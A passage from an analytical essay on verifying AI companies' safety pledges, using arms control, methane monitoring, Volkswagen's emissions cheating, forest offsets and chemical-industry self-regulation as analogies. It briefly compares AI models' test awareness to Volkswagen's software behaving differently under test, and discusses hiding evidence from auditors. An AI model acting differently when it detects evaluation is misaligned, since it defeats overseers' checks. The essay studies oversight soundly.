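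The limit constrained neither side much, so the agreement was what Downs and colleagues would call shallow. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the figure rose overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Experts thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could monitor any of the three limits. The delayed start also gave both sides almost two years to test the large warheads they wanted, and some American tests in that period were two to seven times the future limit.

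### How a legal test could look illegal

An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake. Seismic stations around the world measure the first waves to arrive, correct for distance and average the results into a magnitude. Analysts then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield).

The US government kept its values of a and b secret. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large tests in Nevada, which gives the yield directly:

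log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

But this formula applies to Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and absorbs less. The same explosion therefore has a magnitude about 0.35 higher there, and analysts have to subtract the difference before using the formula.

Suppose the Soviet Union tested a 140-kiloton bomb, which was legal. The explosion would have had a seismic magnitude of 5.68 if set off in Nevada, but 6.03 in Kazakhstan, so the estimated yield would have depended on the correction for the difference between the sites.

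| Correction for Soviet rock | Estimated yield of the 140-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 383 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US figure from 1977 | 216 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 140 kilotons |

With a correction of 0.20, every estimate is 54% too high, and any Soviet test above about 97 kilotons seems to break the treaty. More seismic stations or more tests would not help, because all the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

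American officials had seen this error in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh write that when the government adopted 0.20 in 1977, the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for the main Soviet site, and that the government never gave a reason for the lower figure. Van der Vink and Paine attribute it to the Air Force's scientific reviewers, who wanted a cautious figure that was unlikely to understate Soviet yields. Using it made the United States less likely to miss a violation but more likely to accuse the Soviet Union falsely.

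### The accusations and the experiment that tested them

The Carter administration privately protested Soviet tests, and the Soviet government rejected the complaints. From 1981 to 1990, US officials repeatedly reported "likely" violations. Some critics saw even the small correction of 1977 as an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons became legal because the Carter administration changed its assumptions rather than challenge Moscow.

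Seismologists could check the correction with surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. When Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods on 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a study of the larger tests from 1976 to 1982, also found a large difference between the sites.

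Even with the right correction, each estimate had a random error that officials described as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured within the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of being measured above 600 kilotons. If the errors were independent, three such tests would all have appeared legal only about once in 64,000 attempts. Defense Department witnesses nevertheless told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, as if the Soviet Union could cheat anywhere within that range. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

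The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. One would expect this if both countries tested right up to the limit and the estimates were imprecise. Van der Vink directed this study, so it doesn't independently confirm his later article, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

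The treaty contained a remedy for the disputed correction. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past or new tests for each geologically distinct area, so that both could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify a treaty they thought nobody could check. As a result, the two sides did not exchange the data that would have made checking easier until June 1988. Independent researchers had even less data. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, found published discussion of the yield of only one explosion at the site, a 1965 blast to create a reservoir. They estimated its yield at 111 kilotons, partly from the size of the crater.

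In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union finally let each other measure one of their nuclear tests at close range. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the yield could be estimated from how fast it shortened.

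The governments did not publish the yields, but the rules required them to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* reports that, on that assumption, the experiment agreed with seismologists' earlier estimates of a magnitude difference of around 0.35 between the sites. By the Nevada formula, 100 and 150 kilotons are only 0.14 apart in magnitude, so the correction could be off by about 0.07 either way, before allowing for random error.

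The experiment also embarrassed CORRTEX's sponsors. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a measurement of 140 kilotons from distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument American officials had dismissed as unreliable. The State Department said the test was legal, and it may well have been, since CORRTEX could be wrong by 30%.

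In February 1990, the Bush administration reported to Congress that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. This softened the earlier charge of "likely" violations without fully retracting it. A new protocol that year let each side take close-range measurements of the other's larger tests and use three seismic stations on the other's territory.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the success of the 1988 experiment with bringing about ratification. But the Cold War was also ending, so it is hard to tell how much was due to better measurements rather than improved relations. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so the new checks were never used to measure a Soviet test under the treaty.

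Van der Vink and Paine believe that the argument about measurement was largely a way to delay a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. CORRTEX works only when the testing country announces the test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot find a secret explosion. Negotiators could put off a ban on all tests by spending more time on it. Some of the people who said that this promise could not yet be verified also didn't want a stricter one.

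### Biological weapons: 21 methods and no agreement

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no inspectors or routine checks. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

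By then the treaty's members had begun to look for ways to check compliance. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible methods from a scientific and technical standpoint. In four sessions during 1992 and 1993, the group assessed 21 methods, including reading scientific publications, studying satellite images, interviewing staff, taking samples and installing permanent monitoring instruments. For each method, the experts considered whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

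VEREX concluded that some of the methods would strengthen the treaty. Negotiators then met 24 times between 1995 and 2001 to write a binding protocol. The chairman's 210-page draft of March 2001 provided for an international organisation that would visit declared biological facilities and investigate suspicious ones. In July the US government rejected the draft and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed. The government argued that the protocol would not have improved compliance and would have harmed American security and commercial interests.

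Part of the explanation may be that the methods were weak. The test ban limited a physical quantity that instruments can measure from another continent. The biological treaty bans agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so an inspector has to judge how somebody intends to use them. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that governments want to restrain the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. Even VEREX claimed only that its methods could be useful "to varying degrees" in increasing confidence.

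But imperfect methods can still deter, and critics such as the biologist Matthew Meselson thought the United States had undermined efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one. VEREX's mandate was to study verification methods, and learning more about them could not make governments willing to use them.

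### Rules against hiding the evidence

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I, 1972) limited American and Soviet missiles without on-site inspections. Each side relied on its own means of observation, which the agreements called "national technical means". The phrase covered spy satellites without naming them, at a time when neither government liked to discuss them in public.

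Both sides promised not to interfere with these means, so neither could blind or attack the satellites that watched it. They also promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification, which mattered for missile tests as well as silos. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads were inside. During a test, a missile radioed data about its speed, position and engines to the ground, and the other side could listen in and work out how heavy a warhead the missile could carry. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, explicitly banned encrypting this data when doing so would impede verification.

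These rules were easy to follow because neither side had to admit foreigners to its missile factories or change its normal construction practices. As satellites and listening stations improved, each side could learn more about the other, because both had agreed to leave the evidence in view. An AI company could similarly promise to keep its training logs and old copies of its models, and not to train a model in ways that make its written reasoning less revealing. Auditors might not be able to interpret all of this today, but they could later with better tools.

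### When inspection reveals too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to limits and letting inspectors in, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because an inspection detailed enough to show that a country is complying may also show how to attack it.

They work this out in a model with one country that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. If one leaves out the discount for delay, the first country keeps to the deal when

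[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the value of the deal, which the country loses once the other side discovers the programme. A successful programme becomes visible without monitoring, so the expression in square brackets is the total chance of discovery. The condition resembles the one for companies in the inspection game.

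Suppose that G is 100, S is 20 and k is 2. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch at least a third of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If the chance is 20%, it has to catch 87.5% of them. Suppose also that any inspection that catches more than 60% would reveal where the country keeps its best weapons. A deal is possible when the chance of success is 10%, because inspectors can catch enough programmes without learning where those weapons are. They can't do this when the chance is 20%, so no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

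Coe and Vaynman find the problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its forces were, which one British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In Iraq after 1991, one security office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who examined it could also learn how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had forbidden weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between openness and security. That probably goes too far, since Washington was trying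 to remove Saddam anyway. Still, the case shows why a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt when the inspectors might be spies.

The test ban only partly fits the theory. Both countries observed the limit for years while relying mainly on their own instruments to monitor each other, as the theory predicts when such monitoring is good enough. But Coe and Vaynman give little weight to domestic politics, which seems to explain much of the delay in ratifying the treaty.

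### The INF Treaty: well designed and later abandoned

The best example of a way round the problem is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily miss them. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later decided this was unacceptable because it would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories.

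The final arrangement was narrower. Coe and Vaynman describe how inspectors watched one missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union might hide some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

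The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, while the limits stayed in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Even without inspectors, American intelligence had found what it considered a clear violation, but five years of complaints did not resolve the dispute. By then some American officials also disliked the treaty because it left China free to build such missiles.

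The INF case can't show whether continued inspections would have saved the treaty, because they had lapsed long before it ended. Verification can reveal whether each side is keeping an agreement, but other cases show that a government that no longer wants the agreement can leave it or stop the checks. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists among the abandoned agreements the Open Skies Treaty, whose purpose was to let its members photograph one another's territory from the air. Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

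### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies face a similar conflict between openness and security. An auditor who can confirm how fast a company is improving its models may also learn how it does so, and Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for redacting METR's assessment. The INF sensor dealt with the problem by revealing only one fact, and a secure enclave that reports only a test score works on the same principle. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector, as long as both sides trust it not to leak. Inspectors in Iraq lost that trust because their teams had been infiltrated, and an AI auditor could lose it too if its staff regularly left to work for the company's rivals.

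The test ban is also a warning about estimates. A checker who overestimates how much computing a company's chips do will think some is missing even if the company has hidden nothing. A remedy much like the one used in 1988 would be for the company to run a job of known size while the checker measures the time and power it takes, preferably before anybody makes an accusation.

AI companies have a weaker case than the Soviet Union did for claiming that inspection is too dangerous. A missile base inspector works for a government that might one day attack the base, whereas an AI auditor need not work for a competitor. A government can also order a company to open its records, but no authority has that power over two nuclear states. The theft of model weights by a foreign state is still a real risk.

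In other respects verification is harder for AI. Seismometers on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a distant observer has no way to detect a copied file or a skipped safety test. Each superpower also accepted limits in exchange for the other's restraint, and could resume large tests if the other cheated. The public has no comparable way to retaliate when a company breaks its pledge. Rival companies might retaliate by dropping their own pledges, but that would also harm the public.

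The nuclear limit could also stay the same while the parties worked out how to calibrate their measurements, because 150 kilotons was the same quantity in 1990 as in 1974. Even so, more accurate missiles had made very large warheads less important by then. Compute limits become outdated much faster because frontier training runs keep growing. If a dispute over a compute limit lasted as long as the one over Soviet rock, the limit would be obsolete before the parties settled it.

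A pledge to stay below a set number of FLOP at least resembles the test ban, because a checker can try to measure what the company promised to limit. Pledges to spend compute on safety, or to build models with good intentions, are closer to the biological weapons treaty, because the checker has to judge the company's purpose.

For either kind of pledge, it also matters who decides whether a check is good enough. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the US institutions responsible for judging whether a test ban could be verified opposed further limits on testing. The companies that make AI pledges also hold much of the expertise on whether outsiders can verify them. When a company says a method is not ready, it may be right, but outsiders should ask what evidence would change its mind and whether it is withholding that evidence.

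## Emissions and chemicals: self-reports met by independent measurement

Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the climate about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide over 20 years, so many companies and governments have promised to cut methane emissions. Most oil and gas companies have calculated their emissions instead of measuring them. A company counts its valves, pumps and tanks, multiplies each number by an emission factor (the average release that researchers once measured from that kind of equipment) and adds up the results. Government inventories work in much the same way. Since the early 2010s, researchers have been able to check these figures with aircraft, ground vehicles and satellites, often without asking the operators.

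### Why calculated methane emissions come out too low

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply*, relied mainly on measurements taken downwind of whole sites, with little or no warning to the operators. They found that their results agreed with aircraft surveys of nine producing regions. They estimated that the US industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of the gas it produced. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated 8.1 million tonnes in its inventory. Most of the gap was at the production stage, where they estimated 7.6 million tonnes and the EPA 3.5 million.

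They attribute the gap mainly to faults such as stuck valves and venting tanks, which are rare but release a lot of gas. Suppose a region has 1,000 well sites, of which 990 release 1 kilogram of methane an hour and 10 broken ones release 100 kilograms each. The true total is 1,990 kilograms an hour, about half of it from the broken sites. A team that measures 20 sites at random has an 82% chance of missing all the broken ones, in which case it would estimate a total of 1,000 kilograms, about half the true figure. If its sample includes one broken site, the estimate jumps to 5,950 kilograms, and the team may be tempted to discard the high reading as a fluke.

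Many such teams would be right on average if they could measure any site they chose. But the largest releases are hard and sometimes dangerous to measure up close, and researchers need the operator's permission to enter a site. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that operators with cleaner sites are more likely to agree, and that workers take more care when they know a measurement team is coming. An AI company that volunteers for an audit, or prepares for one, could bias the results in the same ways.

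Outdated emission factors explain little of the gap. When Alvarez and colleagues updated the factors with newer measurements of individual components, the total for production stayed within about 10% of the EPA's. In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) added up the emissions of every component in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas, and got only two-thirds of what other researchers had measured at whole sites. Some equipment releases a lot of gas by design, but less than a tenth as often as would be needed to explain the difference.

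Emissions calculations can be accurate if they use measurements of equipment faults. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* (2021) calculated a total from new component measurements that agreed with the site surveys. Leaks and unintended releases from storage tanks accounted for most of the difference between this total and the official inventory.

Newer surveys have found even larger gaps. In a 2024 analysis of 986,238 aerial measurements in six US regions, Sherwin and colleagues estimated that 2.95% of the gas leaked, compared with 1.01% in the EPA's figures (New England News Collaborative, 2024). Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times that roughly 1% of sites caused about half of the emissions in most cases. The researchers have since issued a correction and released new data and code (*Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*), so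 the original percentages are best treated as approximate.

In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) surveyed regions that produce 70% of the country's onshore oil and gas from an aircraft flying at 12 kilometres. They estimated that the industry there releases about 8 million tonnes of methane a year, which they describe as about five times the EPA's figure. Yet their loss rate, 1.6% of gas production, is lower than the 2.3% that Alvarez and colleagues found. In both studies the official figures were too low, but by different amounts, probably because the studies compared different parts of the industry or used different official figures.

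These surveys mostly test government inventories, but a Canadian survey tested what companies had reported. Festa-Bianchet, Tyner and colleagues (2023), in *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities*, flew a laser instrument over 962 heavy-oil sites in Saskatchewan and checked its readings on the ground at 11 sites. The companies were venting nearly four times as much methane as they had reported. Much of it came from wells with little or negative value, whose owners had little reason to pay for repairs.

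None of this proves the companies lied. A company that correctly applied an approved emission factor could report a figure far below its real emissions and still comply with the rules. Official figures don't necessarily move toward the measurements. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* notes that the EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap with Alvarez and colleagues' estimate from 60% to 70%.

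### Satellite alerts and repairs

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which looks for large plumes in satellite data and notifies the government and the operator. UNEP (2026) reported in June that 13% of its alerts receive a response, meaning that somebody investigated and sent information back, whether or not a repair followed. By then UNEP had issued more than 5,000 alerts and verified just over 40 cases in which an operator had stopped or reduced a release. By November it had verified 46 cases in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

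Fewer than one alert in a hundred has led to a repair that UNEP could verify. That figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because several alerts can concern the same source and operators may fix a leak without telling anyone. UNEP calculates its response rate per source, not per alert, according to New Energy World. The rate had grown about tenfold in the year to October 2025, according to OGN. Ten countries have reached a response rate of 80%, so governments evidently can answer the alerts if they want to.

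In the terms of the inspection game, the chance of detecting a large leak is now high, but the loss from being caught is often close to zero. Many repairs would even save the operator money. The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* estimates that fossil fuel companies release 124 million tonnes of methane a year and could avoid more than 35 million tonnes at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they captured. If companies simply compared gains and penalties, they would already have made those repairs. Companies may have left them undone because they have more profitable uses for the money, or because nobody is responsible for looking for leaks.

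Evidence from the United States suggests that a regulator's involvement helps, but not how much. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026) report in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* that the non-profit Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices this year to companies in 13 states, and about half responded. Its chief executive, Riley Duren, attributed the uneven response to a shortage of staff and to differences in states' incentives and penalties. Only California uses satellite data to enforce its rules.

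Companies have changed their emissions reporting more than their emissions. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary scheme run by UNEP, commits its members to a reduction target, annual reports and better data. Its highest reporting standard requires actual measurements, and OGMP 2.0 (2026) gives members three years to reach it at sites they operate and five at other ventures. The partnership now has 164 members, which produce about 43% of the world's oil and gas, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026). This is a real change, because members are replacing a calculation that was too low with measurements that will often make them look worse.

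Company commitments to near-zero emissions have also spread, from less than 20% of world oil and gas production in 2021 to more than half today. But the IEA sees no sign that total emissions from fossil fuels are falling. It estimates that methane emissions per unit of oil and gas produced have fallen by about 10% since 2019, and that higher production has cancelled out the gain. Emissions might have risen without the pledges, but there is no way to tell from the record.

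Some governments that had turned the promises into law are now moving to repeal or delay the rules. In October 2026, President Trump announced that he was terminating the Biden administration's methane regulations, while the EPA was preparing to remove penalties for the largest leaks. That month, the European Commission proposed delaying monitoring and reporting rules for oil and gas companies by one year, and the European Parliament voted for a three-year delay. American and European officials cited energy prices and supply, as Colman and colleagues report. Poor measurement had become a weak reason for delay, since satellites could by then detect leaks on clear days with an accuracy of 92% to 100%.

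The IEA also describes rules that do not depend on accurate emissions figures. A government can require companies to search for leaks regularly, restrict flaring and ban equipment that releases gas by design. The IEA estimates that methane from oil and gas would fall by more than half if every country did this. Norway banned non-emergency flaring in 1971, long before satellites could measure methane, and now has the lowest emissions per unit of production. AI pledges can also commit companies to specific actions. A promise to run a named test on every model is easier to check than a promise to keep risk below some level, and outsiders can check it before they agree on how to measure the risk.

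### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

Carmakers used to show that their cars met pollution limits by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The engineers put a portable analyser in the back of each car and connected it to the exhaust pipe. The non-profit expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe.

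*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that on the road, a Volkswagen Jetta released 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the US limit allowed, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times as much. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the Volkswagens' emissions on the instrument, the traffic or diesel engines in general.

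Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back afterwards. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the cars, however accurate the equipment, because each repeat gave the software the same cues. Test awareness in AI models creates the same difficulty for a checker, although Volkswagen's engineers built the behaviour in on purpose.

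When the road results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve the next year's diesels without an explanation, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained that software. Independent measurement had exposed the discrepancy, but getting an admission took 16 months and a regulator able to keep Volkswagen's cars off the market.

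Europe took longer to act. By 2011, the European Commission's own researchers had tested diesel cars with portable equipment and found nitrogen oxide emissions far above the limits. Officials began work on a road test that year, but it did not become binding until September 2017, and then only for new models. The scandal probably sped up the test's introduction and made it harder for carmakers to resist.

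Europe's new on-road test came with a looser limit than the laboratory test. In the laboratory, a diesel car could emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, regulators first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 they lowered the factor for new models to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Part of the allowance covered the lower accuracy of portable instruments, and the rest gave carmakers time to adapt. The looser limit narrowed the obligation, which is one of the four outcomes for a pledge that becomes testable.

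Even so, roadside sensors later found that diesel cars approved under the road test emitted far less nitrogen oxides than earlier models that had met the same laboratory limit. The limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre, checked on the road, did more for air quality than the limit of 80 checked only in the laboratory. If an AI company relaxes a threshold just as outside testing begins, observers should therefore compare what the company did before and after, as well as the two thresholds.

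Unlike a voluntary AI pledge, the emissions limit Volkswagen broke was already law. The company paid tens of billions of dollars in fines, repairs and compensation, and some of its managers went to prison. If it had broken only its advertised promise of "clean diesel", the same measurements would have cost it much less.

### Forest credits and the baseline nobody can observe

A company that has promised to offset its emissions can buy carbon credits from a project that protects a forest. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that would have entered the atmosphere without the project. The project's developer first estimates how much forest would have disappeared (the baseline) and subtracts the loss that actually occurred:

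credited saving = baseline loss − observed loss.

Satellites can measure the observed loss well, but nobody can measure the baseline, because it describes what would have happened without the project. Under the older rules, the developer proposed the baseline, and a higher one meant more credits to sell.

Suppose a developer claims that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without protection, and satellites show that it loses 240 with protection. The project receives credit for saving 760 hectares. If similar unprotected forests lose 450 hectares a year, the project saved only about 210, and 72% of the credits correspond to no avoided loss. Even a perfect measurement of the 240 hectares would not reveal the error, which is in the developer's 1,000-hectare claim.

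West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, estimated better baselines for 26 projects in six countries. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose past deforestation together followed that of the project area. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the unprotected areas later lose D₁, D₂ and so on, the estimated saving is

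(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …) − observed loss.

The researchers found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed. The developers of the 18 projects with enough public information had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers estimated that only 5.4 million of these, or about 6%, would have represented real emissions reductions.

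Verra, which issued most such credits, objected that synthetic controls can miss local causes of deforestation. A new road or a gold rush near one forest may have no equivalent near the forests used for comparison. Mitchard and colleagues made a similar case in a rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), and argued that the study's global map of forest loss was unsuited to the task. Mitchard had co-founded a company that sells forest maps to carbon projects, so he has an interest in the market but also knows the maps.

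The objections make the 6% uncertain, but they do not justify the old baselines, which depended on the developers' own choices. A project can also reduce deforestation and still sell far too many credits. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared 40 projects with similar unprotected land and found that deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects during their first five years. The imaginary project above achieves the same cut, from 450 hectares to 240, and still receives more than three times the credit it deserves.

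Verra changed its method in November 2023. It now supplies deforestation data for a whole country or region and allocates the expected loss among projects by risk, so developers can no longer choose a convenient comparison area. Projects must renew their baselines every six years. Work on the method began before the 2023 study came out, so the study was not the only reason for the change. The baseline is still an estimate, but developers, who benefit from a high one, have less influence over it.

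Some buyers also stopped calling products "carbon neutral". Since September 2026, European Union law has prohibited such claims when they depend on offsets. The reporting rules have changed too, but it is too early to know whether the new credits protect more forest.

AI companies sometimes make claims that depend on the same kind of hidden baseline. If a company says its safety framework delayed a release by three months, an auditor can confirm the release date but cannot observe when the company would otherwise have released the model. A dated internal plan, with a hash logged before the safety review began, would at least show that the company did not invent the earlier date afterwards.

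### Responsible Care before and after outside certification

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the AI pledges most closely. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the 1980s, the main American chemical industry association made its members sign a code on pollution, accidents and dealing with local communities. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside verification that members followed the code, and it expelled nobody for breaking it.

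Outsiders could still compare members with other companies, because a 1986 US law requires plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for plant size and industry. The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their size. Their pollution fell after they joined, as it did across the industry, but seems to have fallen more slowly than non-members' pollution.

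Members' emissions fell, and an association that published only that figure could have called it a success. The comparison with non-members shows that little of the fall can be attributed to the code. But the companies that polluted more may also have had older plants that were harder to clean up, in which case membership would not have caused their slower progress.

*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses statistical methods and data from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of membership from the kinds of company that joined. Plants owned by members released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

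Both studies use figures that the plants report themselves, often calculated with emission factors. If signing the code led members to look harder for leaks, they would have reported more pollution without releasing more. Methane companies that switch from calculation to measurement will face the same problem. King and Lenox's results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the code made members clean up faster, but they are weaker evidence that it made them worse.

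The same programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that membership cut accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. An explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the plant's owner, whereas a slow chemical release mostly harms neighbours and workers. Companies may have followed the part of the code that served their own interests. A single score for compliance with Responsible Care would have hidden this difference, which is a reason to examine each promise in an AI accord separately.

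The association strengthened the programme in the early 2000s by requiring members to publish standard performance figures and, from the middle of the decade, to have an outside auditor certify their management systems. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for controlling pollution and follows them, but not how much it releases, so a plant with well-documented procedures can pass despite high emissions.

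The effect of certification on pollution is much less clear than the effect of the code before it. Every member had to be certified, so researchers have no uncertified members to compare against. They can compare members with non-members, but companies that dislike outside auditors can leave the association, and the remaining members may then look better even if none of them has changed. The promise and the reporting rules clearly became stricter, but the evidence does not settle whether conduct improved as a result.

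An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides firmer evidence about outside auditors. Plants there already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, in which the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

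Under the old system, 29% of the audits reported that soot and dust from a plant's chimney were within the legal limit when they were not. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ). Both groups had compulsory audits by outside firms throughout, so the improvement came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

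The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the common fund, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. The plants also faced a regulator that could close them, whereas the signatories of the 2026 White House accord do not, and each signatory hires its own auditor.

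## What companies have done when their own pledges came due

AI companies' pledges have mostly come due without any new instrument, unlike the claims of oil companies and carmakers, which were tested with aircraft, satellites and portable analysers. A pledge came due when a date written into it passed or a model came close to a capability threshold it specified. Most safety frameworks also exist in several dated versions, so anyone can see which words a company changed and what was about to happen when it changed them.

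### Missed deadlines

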